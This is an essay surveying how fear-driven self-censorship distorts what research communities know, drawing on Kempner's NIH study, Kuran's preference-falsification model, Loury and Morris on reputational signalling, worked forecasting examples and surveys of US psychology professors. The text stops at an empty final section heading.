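# Epistemic costs when research communities avoid politically dangerous topics

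## What it means for researchers to avoid a dangerous subject

Researchers sometimes avoid a subject, or change how they write about it, because they fear for their jobs, grants, alliances or reputations. In October 2003 a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) a list of more than 250 research grants, most of them on sex and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended every one and withdrew no money. Yet when the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed the researchers almost three years later for *The Chilling Effect* (2008), about a quarter of the 82 who answered said they had reframed or dropped studies because of the affair.

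Choices like these affect what a field knows, and therefore the forecasts and advice it gives to other people. It is an open question how much damage the silence does, and whether it sometimes has benefits that outweigh the damage.

### Terms

*Self-censorship* is choosing not to study, say or publish something one believes relevant, for fear of the consequences. One researcher whom Kempner interviewed had a proposal that reviewers had already commented on, but held it back after sensing that nobody in power wanted to fund work on men who have sex with men. Such decisions can be hard to distinguish from ordinary grant-writing, since every applicant adjusts research plans to what funders want. Kempner counted a decision as self-censorship only when the researcher attributed it to the controversy. This makes the category clearer, but it relies on people's memory of their own motives two or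 three years later.

A *chilling effect* is a drop in lawful speech or research caused by the threat of punishment. The usual American example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". Research stayed legal, but according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, people read the amendment as a ban, and federally funded work on firearm injury effectively stopped. Congress also cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount meant for that research, so part of the drop came from lack of money. John Lott is among those who deny that there was much of a drop. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019), he told a House subcommittee that the story of blocked research was "an article of faith". The publication counts in *Temporal trend of research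 related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* show a decline that began around 2000 and lasted a decade, but they don't show how much of it was due to fear and how much to lost funding.

*Topic avoidance* means leaving a whole subject undiscussed, rather than hiding one conclusion or changing the wording. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that 20% of the 4,003 US researchers surveyed in autumn 2025 had avoided certain research topics because of state laws or policies. The share was 29% in states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts", mostly about race and gender. Those laws mainly restrict classroom teaching, so much of this avoidance is also a chilling effect. Fewer than 3% of those invited took part, and the sample may lean toward researchers with a grievance.

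*Soft censorship* discourages an idea through social or career penalties, without a formal ban, as when a department chair tells a junior colleague that a certain project will hurt her chances of tenure. *Preference falsification*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran, is publicly stating a preference different from one's private preference because of social pressure. A professor falsifies his preference if he gives in to such pressure and signs an open letter for a policy he would vote against in a secret ballot. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. For example, nine of the twelve people on a grant panel doubt that a programme works, but each of the nine hears no objection and concludes that few others share her doubt.

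### Who censors, and why

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed classification of such cases. It defines scientific censorship as action meant to keep a particular scientific idea from an audience for reasons other than poor science. It classes actions against a person as discrimination instead. In hard censorship, an authority uses its power to stop an idea from spreading, as when a government bans a book or a journal retracts a sound paper. Soft censorship works through ostracism, a damaged reputation, or the threat of either.

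Clark and colleagues distinguish four kinds of censor: governments, institutions (such as universities, journals, professional societies and funders), individuals (peers, reviewers, donors and activists), and researchers who censor themselves. Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think 2026* (2026) records the first kind in Russia and Afghanistan, where academics have been arrested, prosecuted and imprisoned. Institutions can silence academics without imprisoning them. Times Higher Education's *Academics’ public voice ‘silenced by culture of fear’* (2026) links the "disappearance of the academic as a public intellectual" to money trouble and to institutional pressure not to speak out. In practice, the four kinds overlap. According to Clark and colleagues, rival professors were the main drivers of Galileo's persecution, and they appealed to the Church to punish him.

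Peers have more influence over researchers than their lack of formal power suggests. Cory Clark, the lead author, pointed out in the Undark interview *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* that scientists decide whom to hire, promote and honour, so nearly everything a scientist wants depends on the good opinion of other scientists. Her own field, behavioural science, leans left, and most of the pressure there falls on right-leaning ideas. She expects that a right-leaning field would have the same problem with different targets. The NIH list and the "divisive concepts" laws show that pressure from the right already reaches researchers from outside the university.

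Clark and colleagues list five motives for censorship. Censors may want to protect their own reputations (self-protection), look virtuous (self-enhancement), spare the author trouble (benevolence), shield third parties from the content (a prosocial motive), or control the story and punish the author (a punitive motive). One act can have several motives. A supervisor who steers a student away from a study of race, for example, may be protecting both the student and herself. The paper's main claim is that much of the censorship inside science is protective in this way. That claim rests on argument and other people's surveys, and many of the 39 authors acknowledge that they were already worried about growing censoriousness.

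### Telling censorship from ordinary rejection

Science depends partly on filtering out weak work, and rejecting a paper that fails ordinary standards is not censorship. But those standards are loose. Novelty, interest and "fit" are matters of taste, and nearly every paper has flaws. A reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can therefore exaggerate a real flaw, perhaps without noticing that they would have excused it in a paper they liked.

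Authors can also deceive themselves by believing that a paper rejected for its flaws was censored. Several scientists have said that journals censored their challenges to mainstream views on COVID-19. Clark and colleagues observe that such charges are hard to confirm, because nobody can see how a journal would have treated a paper with the same methods and the opposite result.

In an experiment that Clark and colleagues recount, ethics boards received research proposals that were identical except for whose mistreatment they would test. The boards rejected proposals to study discrimination against white men more often than proposals to study discrimination against women and minorities. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but applied them unevenly, which could be detected only by comparing their decisions across proposals. Self-censorship is even harder to detect because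 there is no rejection letter for a paper that nobody wrote.

### What a researcher can hold back

A researcher under pressure can avoid a word, stop stating a view openly, drop a subject or abandon a conclusion. These choices have quite different consequences for knowledge.

Wording is the easiest thing for researchers to change. About half of the NIH grantees (51%) told Kempner that they had cut "red flag" terms from the titles and abstracts of later applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one explained. Most considered the changes cosmetic, but others complained that they made the newest work hard to find in the NIH's database. One said that the changes NIH staff recommended could amount to doing "a different project".

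Researchers who avoid certain words may also avoid the subjects those words describe, and this can be partly measured. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, compared economics working papers from before and after early 2025, when a list of words that US agencies were flagging in research documents became public. At universities that depend more on federal money, the share of papers using a flagged word in the context of gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to less dependent universities. About half of the fall came from papers whose central question was one of those subjects. This suggests that some economists changed what they studied, though a few may have kept the same question and changed only the wording.

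A view that a researcher states only in private still does some good, because her friends hear it and can act on it. People who don't talk to her, such as an official who reads only the published report, miss it, though an anonymous poll can give them some of what they missed.

When researchers drop a subject, its questions go unanswered, but others can at least see the gap and may fill it. After 1996 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, kept funding studies of guns, but not the same ones as the health agencies. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of the studies funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the Institute.

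A hidden conclusion is worse than a gap in one respect. The literature looks complete, so readers lack the caution that ignorance of a neglected subject tends to produce. The hidden conclusion is usually a *taboo conclusion*, an empirical claim that people expect to be punished for endorsing, whether or not it is true. Suppose that most studies of a question contradict a popular claim and that most of those go unpublished. Readers will then find a body of published work that supports the claim, as Clark and colleagues illustrate with a diagram, and will have no particular reason to doubt it.

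### From silence to bad judgment

Avoiding a subject can impair a group's judgment in three ways: nobody gathers the evidence, someone gathers it but does not share it, or everyone takes the silence for agreement.

Evidence that nobody collects at the time may be lost permanently, because researchers who get funding later cannot go back and measure a year such as 2003. Between 2020 and 2022, federal agencies awarded more than $150 million for research on preventing firearm injuries, but *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* reports that the long pause before then had left disordered, fragmented data that were useful only for narrow studies.

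In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gives an example of evidence that people hold but do not share. Three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know two reasons to think it will hold, which are that the materials are right and the structural engineering is sound. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break. One knows about heavy rain, another about a faulty spillway, and the third about a badly maintained outlet pipe. If all the reasons carry equal weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break, and so reasonably concludes that it is safe. Nobody lies, but because they don't mention the problems they know about, they miss that their combined evidence, by three reasons to two, suggests the dam will break.

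Joshi concludes that knowing about the pressure is itself a reason to be less confident. He compares it to drawing ten marbles from the top of a well-shaken jar. Getting eight blue and two red is decent evidence that the jar is mostly blue, until one learns that the red marbles are heavier and sink. The argument shows which way to adjust one's confidence, but not by how much. An engineer who suspects her colleagues of keeping quiet still doesn't know whether they are hiding two bad signs or none.

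Mistaking silence for agreement can do harm even when every relevant fact has been published, because people also treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence. When doubters say nothing, the consensus looks stronger, and the next doubter finds it harder to speak. Kuran built a theory of public opinion on this mechanism. Clark and colleagues describe the same loop in science and add that scholars who feel unwelcome may leave the field. The scholars who remain then do agree, but the evidence for their view is no stronger than before.

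Researchers can use forecasts to measure the damage. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters usually average it over many forecasts. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and answering "50%" every time earns 0.25.

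Suppose there are ten dams like the one in the example, and six will fail. Engineers who pooled what they knew might give each dam a 60% chance of failing. They would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on each dam that failed and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 on each dam that held, for an average of 0.24. Engineers who kept their bad news to themselves might give each dam a 20% chance. They would score 0.64 on each failure and 0.04 on each of the others, for an average of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by giving every dam a 50% chance. The difference between the two groups' averages, 0.16, is the square of 0.40, the amount by which withholding bad news lowered the forecast.

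The method requires a clear question and a known outcome, so it cannot score a group that never dared to ask about the dam.

### Why avoidance might cost little, or be wise

Avoiding dangerous subjects may matter less than it seems. Most research projects change nobody's mind, and that may also be true of the ones that frightened researchers drop. Pressure also makes some researchers more determined. About 10% of the NIH grantees told Kempner that the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finish the work and publicise it, though members of this group also censored themselves.

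Social pressure can improve what people believe. Joshi grants this for cases where laypeople keep sharing a misleading piece of evidence that real experts have already weighed, such as a small study that appears to link a vaccine to autism. But he says the experts must be free to disagree among themselves. If they aren't, like the three engineers, their assurance is worth much less.

Some true information is dangerous to spread, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this risk an information hazard. Clark and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to weigh harms before publishing work that raises the risk of nuclear war or a pandemic. They allow that censorship may sometimes do more good than harm, but they could not agree on whether it ever does. In her Undark interview, Clark said that holding back a finding for fear of harming others could be laudable, but that nobody knows whether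 scholars' fears of harm are accurate.

Avoiding one topic can also protect funding for work on others. Most of the NIH grantees believed that careful wording, and occasionally abandoning a study, would preserve funding for the rest of their research on sex, and only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to do. They may have been right. In Scientific American's *If you study prostitutes, would you tell the NIH?*, the NIH's acting director, Raynard Kington, said that the agency's support for research on AIDS, sex and drugs had not changed. Kempner could not easily check funding levels by searching the grant database, because the grantees had removed the relevant search terms.

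## Models of how silence misleads a community

A survey like Kempner's counts the researchers who held back but can't show how far their silence misled everyone else. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied that question with simplified models in which some people choose what to say and others draw conclusions from it. The best-known model began as an attempt to explain why revolutions tend to look inevitable afterwards although hardly anyone predicted them.

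### Why so few people foresaw 1989

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) collects failures to foresee the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, including some by people who had good information and a lot to lose by being wrong. Three days before the Romanovs fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd cabled London that there were some disorders, "but nothing serious". The CIA studied Iran and judged the Shah's position very secure sixteen months before he fled the country in January 1979. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the movement against the Shah from exile, told close associates that the Shah would put it down.

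Kuran's explanation starts from preference falsification. He writes the value to a person of taking a public stand as a sum:

V(y) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is her private position and y her public one. R is reputation, or what she gains from being known to hold y, and it grows with the number of people who already side with y. N is integrity, which is highest when y equals x and falls as the two move apart, because pretending is unpleasant. The sum leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person's stand has so little effect on the outcome that she ignores that effect and considers only what speaking up would do to her own life.

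The economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory had no integrity term, so everyone in it changes sides as soon as the other side offers them more. Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters stuck with him at great risk even after he had lost. In Kuran's model, the people who privately like the old regime most are the last to leave it.

As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer. At some size, a person loses less by joining than by continuing to pretend. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes this point as the "revolutionary threshold" in Kuran's theory. The angrier a person is in private, the lower her threshold.

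Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) has an example with ten people. Each has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already oppose the government before he or she will. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, and the opposition stays at 10% because nobody else is willing to join at that level. Then the second person has a nasty encounter at a government office, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, bringing the opposition to 20%, which is enough for the third person to join. That makes 30%, which is enough for the fourth, and so on up to 90%. The tenth person, whose threshold is 100, does not join.

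If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same incident would have raised the opposition from 10% to only 20%. Before the incident, an observer would have seen one dissenter and nine loyal citizens in both societies. Even with a secret ballot, the observer might not have been able to distinguish them, since the ballot would show whom people favoured but not how many others had to speak out before they would.

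In the 1989 paper, Kuran measures this hidden instability by what he calls revolutionary potential. It is the size of the possible shift in public support, minus the jump in expected support needed to start it, all divided by the largest shift possible. Three of his imaginary societies look equally calm, with no open opposition. In the first, no rumour or shock could start a revolution, so the potential is 0. In the second, if people came to believe that more than half of the population supported the opposition, its support would settle at 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the third, a belief that just over a fifth supported the opposition would be enough to raise its support to 100%, so the potential is 0.8.

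Kuran argues that Eastern Europe in 1989 was like the third society. People who detested their governments hid it, which made those governments look invincible to foreigners and to their own citizens. He got a West German polling institute to ask East Germans in early 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. About 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People tend to remember events as more predictable than they were, so the true share of surprised people was probably even higher.

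### An explanation or an excuse

If Kuran is right, a forecaster in 1988 could not have named the month in which the Berlin Wall would open. The timing depended on how much public opposition each person needed to see before joining it. Nobody knew these exact thresholds, and people often didn't know their own. Kuran (1995) argues in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will therefore continue to surprise observers.

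Forecasters still should not have been sure that the regimes would last, even if they couldn't predict the month of collapse. The theory doesn't justify that certainty, because anyone who knows that people are afraid to complain should treat the absence of complaints as weak evidence of contentment. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have given collapse a modest chance every year, seen none for decades, and still ended up better calibrated than colleagues who gave it almost no chance.

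There was also some evidence about private opinion. The Czechoslovak government ran polls and printed the results in a bulletin, warning its researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". In 1983 the American magazine *Public Opinion* carried an article by Henry Hart on how people in five East European countries would vote if they could. Kuran says that ordinary citizens don't poll one another because a poll costs money and mostly benefits other people. That is a fair point about ordinary citizens, but it is less convincing about an intelligence agency.

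Some forecasters did not base their predictions on private opinion. The sociologist Randall Collins, who contributed to the same 1995 journal symposium on prediction, had argued in the 1980s that the Soviet empire would decline because it was geopolitically overextended. His forecast covered decades rather than months. Still, it suggests that hidden preferences were only one reason most experts missed what was coming.

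Small differences in thresholds also decide less than they appear to. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model, a group of 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. One person starts and everyone follows, but if the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody joins the starter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) added occasional mistakes to this model, so that simulated people sometimes joined a little too early or too late. A small amount of this noise removed most of the unpredictability, and whether the group acted could again be predicted well from how strongly it wanted to.

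Kuran's ten-person example shows why. With the original thresholds, before anything happened at the government office, if any of the eight people in the middle joins on a whim for long enough that the others notice, the opposition rises to 20% and then to 90%. In the version where the third person's threshold is 30, the same thing happens unless the person acting on a whim is the second one. So if people are a bit erratic, both societies are likely to tip sooner or later, and a forecaster who knew their private opinions could predict this. Macy and Evtushenko used simulations and did not test their results on real uprisings. If the results hold up, the main obstacle to forecasting in 1989 was that people hid their opinions, and better information about those opinions would have helped a good deal.

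### Does the theory fit every revolution?

Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so a theorist can choose them afterwards to fit the outcome, inferring an unbroken chain of people ready to follow one another if the government fell, or a gap in the chain if it survived. Kuran accuses his rivals of much the same thing when he writes that after a revolution "almost any writer with a modicum of imagination" can construct an explanation to suit almost any social theory.

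Kuran's examples of what triggers a revolution vary. In France and Iran it was a relaxation of repression, and in Petrograd it was inexperienced regiments together with a bread queue, a lockout and a Women's Day march. In the 1989 paper a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution but never start one, whereas in the 1991 example one woman's anger starts it. Kuran later extended the idea to the Arab uprisings in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, and said that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly. Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, adds the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Americans vote in secret, so hidden preferences could have made those results surprising only by distorting what people told pollsters and neighbours.

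A second complaint is that the theory leaves out organisations and institutions. Tom Slee's *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) makes this objection to the talk of "Twitter revolutions" in 2011, which it traces back to Granovetter, Kuran and others. A trade union or a mosque can reveal how many people are angry, but it can also plan a strike, feed the strikers and protect them from arrest.

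Some parts of the theory are testable, though. It implies that misery alone is a poor predictor of revolt, and Kuran cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and hardship. It also implies that new revolutionary governments will persecute their own supporters, because they can't tell believers from people who switched sides to be safe. The Jacobins, Stalin and the Islamic Republic all did this. But Kuran picked these cases, and other theories can also explain purges. A proper test would measure private and public opinion in advance and then track whether a revolt followed, preferably in many countries, including some where none did.

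Kuran compares the inner tension of his silent citizens to that of scientists in Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, who accumulate facts that their paradigm can't explain. Academics rarely face a secret police, but the first researcher to voice a doubt is still punished more than the tenth.

### What listeners infer from a speaker

In Kuran's model, citizens keep quiet because the opposition is weak. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), the economist Glenn Loury examined people who keep quiet because of what others would conclude about their character if they spoke, a situation closer to that of a researcher among colleagues.

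His argument has two premises. The people most faithful to a community's values are, by and large, also the ones who most want its good opinion, and the community shuns people who say offensive things. So when somebody says something offensive, a listener who knows nothing else about him should think it more likely that he doesn't share those values. She can reach this conclusion without being prejudiced or hysterical, just by considering who is willing to be shunned.

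Loury's main illustration is the campaign in the 1980s to make American universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Imagine 100 university presidents, of whom 80 care a great deal about fighting racism and 20 don't. Half of each group thinks selling the shares is unwise. If all 50 doubters speak, 40 of them are committed to fighting racism, the same 80% as among all the presidents, so students can't infer a president's values from criticism of the policy. Now suppose students begin to suspect critics of not caring about racism. Thirty of the 40 committed doubters go quiet, while the ten uncommitted ones, who mind the suspicion less, keep speaking. The suspicion is now true of half the remaining critics, which makes criticism riskier, and eight more committed doubters drop out. That leaves only 12 open critics, ten of them uncommitted, although 50 presidents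 still think the policy is unwise.

These numbers are invented, but Loury thinks something similar happened. He says that presidents who cared more about racism probably feared the students' disapproval more and gave in sooner, until open resistance accurately signaled a lack of commitment. American activists even dismissed Helen Suzman, a South African politician who opposed sanctions but had spent her life fighting apartheid. Loury objects that universities adopted the policy without seriously discussing whether it would work, though he doesn't claim it was a mistake. He has no evidence of what the presidents privately believed, and he describes the crucial step in his argument only as "plausible to suppose".

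The same process makes a debate look more polarised than it is. Loury compares it to Gresham's law, under which people hoard good money and spend the bad. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves for fear of being mistaken for zealots, so the opinions that circulate are mostly those of zealots. An outsider who reads only the published exchange will misjudge both how many people disagree and how reasonable they are.

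A speaker can't easily avoid suspicion by explaining herself. "Some of my best friends are..." began as a sincere disclaimer, but listeners now hear it as a warning that a bigoted remark is coming. Complaining about the taboo also raises suspicion, since the people with the most to gain from abolishing a taboo are those who want to break it. A community can therefore find it hard to discuss its silence, even when most members would like to.

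Facts can become suspect in the same way as opinions. If known opponents of a cause keep citing a finding, a supporter who reports it will sound like one of them. In 1976 the president of the American Sociological Association and other prominent members tried to have the sociologist James Coleman censured after he reported that citywide busing to desegregate schools caused white families to leave. Loury says Coleman turned out to be right, and policymakers had relied for years on the assumption that he was wrong.

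Loury's first premise is open to doubt. He mentions the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that a member who risks punishment for the good of the group may be showing the truest loyalty. If the most devoted members are also the bravest, an offensive remark is weak evidence of bad values. The argument also works only if listeners know little about the speaker. In a small research field, people have often read each other's work for twenty years, so a single awkward remark should not change their opinions of each other much.

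One of Loury's own cases suggests that a good reputation may protect a speaker less than his theory implies. In 1988 Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht pogrom. He condemned Nazi violence, but he also described, in their own terms, why so many Germans had admired Hitler. He was a well-known opponent of Nazism and supporter of Israel, and nobody accused him of antisemitism, but he still had to resign. His listeners seem to have punished him for the words alone, without drawing any conclusion about his values. If so, a taboo can persist even when the reasoning Loury uses to explain it no longer applies.

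### The adviser who tells the truth to nobody

*Political Correctness* (2001), by the economist Stephen Morris, gives a similar argument in mathematical form and reaches a bleaker conclusion. In his model, an adviser knows something useful and wants the same outcome as the decision maker she advises. She would have no reason to mislead him if he were certain of that, but he thinks she might be biased.

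Suppose a minister asks an economist whether an affirmative action programme works. He thinks that one economist in four is a bigot who would recommend ending it regardless of the evidence. Honest economists find against the programme half the time. Out of eight economists, two are bigots who say "end it", three are honest and say "end it", and three are honest and say "keep it". The chance that the economist is a bigot therefore rises from 25% to 40% if she says "end it" and falls to zero if she says "keep it".

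An honest economist who found against the programme now has a reason to say "keep it" anyway, and the minister can work this out. Once every honest adviser says "keep it" whatever she has found, that advice contains no information about the programme. Advice to end it is also uninformative, because it comes only from bigots, who would have given it in any case. The minister should therefore ignore both. Morris proved that when the adviser cares enough about her reputation, no information gets through. The minister then has no reason to believe even an economist who sincerely supports the programme.

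In the repeated version of the model, the adviser protects her reputation only because she wants the minister to listen to her next time, when she may know something more important. Her motive is public-spirited rather than vain or cowardly, but when every honest adviser does the same, their advice becomes worthless.

If Morris's adviser cares less about her reputation, she does convey some information. She can only make assertions, whereas a researcher can publish her data and let people check them, so the damage should be smaller in open science than in confidential advice to a minister. Luca Braghieri has since tested a related prediction experimentally by comparing what students state in public and in private.

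### What readers can recover from a censored literature

Publishing data helps only if researchers publish all of it. Suppose 20 studies have tested a claim, X, and each had a 60% chance of reaching the right answer. Twelve came out against X and eight for it. Each study multiplies the odds in favor of its conclusion by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The eight studies for X cancel eight of those against it, which leaves four against, and 1.5⁴ is about 5. A reader who started with even odds should now put the odds that X is false at about 5 to 1.

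But X is popular, and researchers leave three quarters of the studies against it unpublished. Readers therefore see three studies against X and eight for it. The conclusion they should draw depends on what else they know.

| What the reader knows | Odds after reading |
|---|---|
| The results of all 20 studies | 5 to 1 against X |
| The 11 published studies, with no suspicion that others exist | 7.6 to 1 for X |
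| The 11 published studies, and that three quarters of unwelcome results stay in the drawer | 1.9 to 1 against X |
| The 11 published studies, that researchers ran 20, and that only unwelcome results stay in the drawer | 5 to 1 against X |

The naive reader has read five more studies for X than against it, which multiplies her odds on X by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. She is confidently wrong about the balance of the evidence, even though every paper she read was honest.

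A reader who knows the withholding rate can work out how many unwelcome papers to expect. If X is true, 40% of studies come out against it and a quarter of those appear, so unwelcome papers make up 0.10/(0.10 + 0.60), or one seventh, of what gets published. If X is false, the share is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.40), or three elevenths. She has seen three in eleven, which favours the view that X is false, but only mildly, because she would expect between one and two unwelcome papers in eleven even if X were true. The exact calculation gives odds of 1.9 to 1. Knowing the withholding rate corrects the direction of her mistake, but most of the strength of the original evidence is still lost.

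The last reader recovers all the missing evidence because she can count the unreported studies and knows which way their results pointed. This supports public registers, where researchers record a study before they know its result. Registers don't help with studies that researchers were too frightened to start. These numbers also assume that the studies are independent. If the studies share a flaw, even the full set of 20 provides evidence weaker than 5 to 1.

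### Forecasts that leave something out

A group may also have all the relevant data and refuse to discuss one possible event. Imagine an institute that forecasts whether the government will cut a vaccination programme next year. The institute depends on the goodwill of both main parties, so its analysts don't discuss who will win the coming election. The opposition has a 30% chance of winning. If it wins, there is an 80% chance that it cuts the programme. If it loses, the chance of a cut is 20%. The right forecast is

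0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

Analysts who write as though there were no election say 20%. As with the dams, the expected Brier penalty is the square of the error, which is 0.18² = 0.0324. This raises their expected score from 0.236 to 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always answering "50%". The error may also change what people do. A health agency that prepares for a cut whenever the risk exceeds 30% would prepare if it relied on the correct forecast of 38%, but not if it relied on the institute's 20%.

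In general the penalty is the square of *p* × *d*, where *p* is the probability of the avoided event and *d* is the difference it makes to the outcome. If the opposition's chance of winning were 3%, the penalty would be a hundred times smaller. If both parties would treat the programme alike, *d* would be zero and the analysts could ignore the election without penalty. A botanist who never mentions politics can probably forecast when cherry trees will bloom just as accurately. People disagree about how many subjects can be studied in isolation like this. Scott Alexander's parable about lightning, in which a false dogma about thunder obstructs other inquiries, is meant to show that there are fewer than people think.

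Forecasters can also take account of an event without mentioning it. Suppose that governments have cut programmes like this one in 38% of past years, partly because elections brought in hostile parties. An analyst who quotes the historical rate gets the right answer without offending anyone. This works as long as the political situation resembles the past, so it is least reliable when politics is changing fast. If the opposition's chances rise to 70%, the right forecast becomes 0.62, and an analyst who still says 0.38 incurs a penalty of 0.0576, which is larger than the institute's penalty for ignoring the election.

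### When it is reasonable to rely on silence

People often draw conclusions from silence, and much of what they know depends on it. Someone who has heard no news of an earthquake in Paris today can be confident that there hasn't been a big one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg defended this reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). He argued that it works when someone is in a position to learn of such events and would reliably report them, enough time has passed, and the report would have reached the person drawing the conclusion.

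Fear can break the second of these conditions without any visible sign. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a popular teaching method harms some pupils. If researchers would have reported the harm with 90% probability, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to about 9%. If fear cuts the chance of a report to 30%, the same silence should lower it only to about 41%. Goldberg can correctly reply that his conditions don't hold in the second case, so the inference is a bad one, but this doesn't help a reader who can't tell which case she is in.

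She can find out more by checking whether the field has published other findings that embarrassed it, and what happened to the people who published them. She can also look for researchers who don't face the same pressure, such as those in another country or discipline. If they have studied the question and found no harm either, their silence is much stronger evidence that there is none.

Joshi's argument, that people should trust a consensus less when they know dissenters are likely to be penalized, starts from the same weakness. One good reply is that social pressure also supports plenty of true beliefs. A doctor who denied that smoking causes cancer would lose her colleagues' respect, but that is no reason to doubt that it does. Most of the people who gathered the evidence were under no such pressure, and the tobacco industry had every incentive to pay for evidence on the other side. Pressure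 weakens a consensus only to the extent that it hid evidence or honest opinions, and sometimes it began after the question had been settled.

Another reply is that the argument is too convenient. Almost anyone who dislikes a consensus can point to some pressure behind it, and Joshi leaves open how large the discount should be, which can change the conclusion. In the example of the 20 studies, a reader who believes that researchers withhold three quarters of unwelcome results should conclude from the eleven published papers that X is probably false, while a reader who believes that they withhold half should conclude that X is probably true, by about 1.7 to 1. To settle the matter, they need an estimate of how often researchers hold back, which they can't get just by thinking harder about social pressure.

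## Surveys of how often academics hold back

The simplest way to find out how often researchers hold back is to ask them in confidence. Since 2018, several groups have surveyed American psychologists, American researchers in general, and China specialists in many countries. About a tenth of academics in some surveys admit to having dropped work out of caution, while nine tenths in another say they are at least somewhat likely to censor themselves. Much of that difference arises because the surveys asked different questions.

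### Ten taboo conclusions in psychology

To find out which conclusions psychologists consider taboo, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 41 scholars in early 2021 for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. The scholars most often named genetic or evolutionary explanations for differences between groups, especially where women do worse than men or Black people do worse than white people. The team picked ten conclusions from the answers, choosing them for variety as well as for how often they came up. They included the claims that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence, that academia discriminates against Black people, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives.

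In late 2021 the team emailed 4,603 psychology faculty at 133 leading American universities, and 470 answered at least some of the questions. For each conclusion, professors used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their belief if the subject came up at a conference or a similar setting, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

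For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. Average confidence in six of them was within ten points of the middle of the scale. It was lowest, at 21, for the claim that demographic diversity in the workplace often leads to worse performance, and highest, at 66, for the claim that biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people. Few professors wanted to discourage research on any of the ten.

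Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the conclusion, and individual answers ranged from 0 to 100. The slider measured how reluctant psychologists thought they would feel in a conversation, not whether they kept quiet, so an average of 40 does not mean that 40% of them censor themselves.

The professors also rated what they would risk by sharing their own views on these subjects. They worried most about attacks on social media (an average of 64 out of 100), ostracism (55) and being stigmatised or called names (53). Career damage averaged 45 and being fired 18, although about 60% saw at least some risk of being fired. Tenured professors were as reluctant to speak and as afraid as untenured ones. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure protects professors' jobs but doesn't stop colleagues from shunning them.

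### Would colleagues really punish them?

The survey also described a scholar who explains a racial or sex difference in some valued outcome, such as education or income, by genes or evolution. Professors rated how strongly they would support various actions against this person. Average support was 93 out of 100 for ordinary scientific criticism, 25 for removal from leadership positions, 23 for disinvitation from talks, 15 for refusal to hire or promote, 12 for refusal to publish the work regardless of its merits, and 6 for firing. Women, younger professors and those further to the left tended to be more supportive of punishment.

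These averages don't show how many professors would punish a colleague. An average of 12 could come from a few strong supporters or from many people with slight sympathy for the idea. But most of the sample was clearly against it. Professors gave colleagues who petition to have papers retracted on moral grounds an average rating of 26, on a scale from 0 (maximum contempt) to 100 (maximum admiration).

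So the profession may be more tolerant than its members fear, a case of pluralistic ignorance. Clark and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because they didn't ask professors to guess what their colleagues thought. The fear might also be justified even if only a small minority is hostile. Suppose that one psychologist in ten would reject a certain paper whatever its quality. If the paper goes to three reviewers and an editor, the chance that at least one of them would reject it for this reason is about one in three.

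### The people who keep quiet

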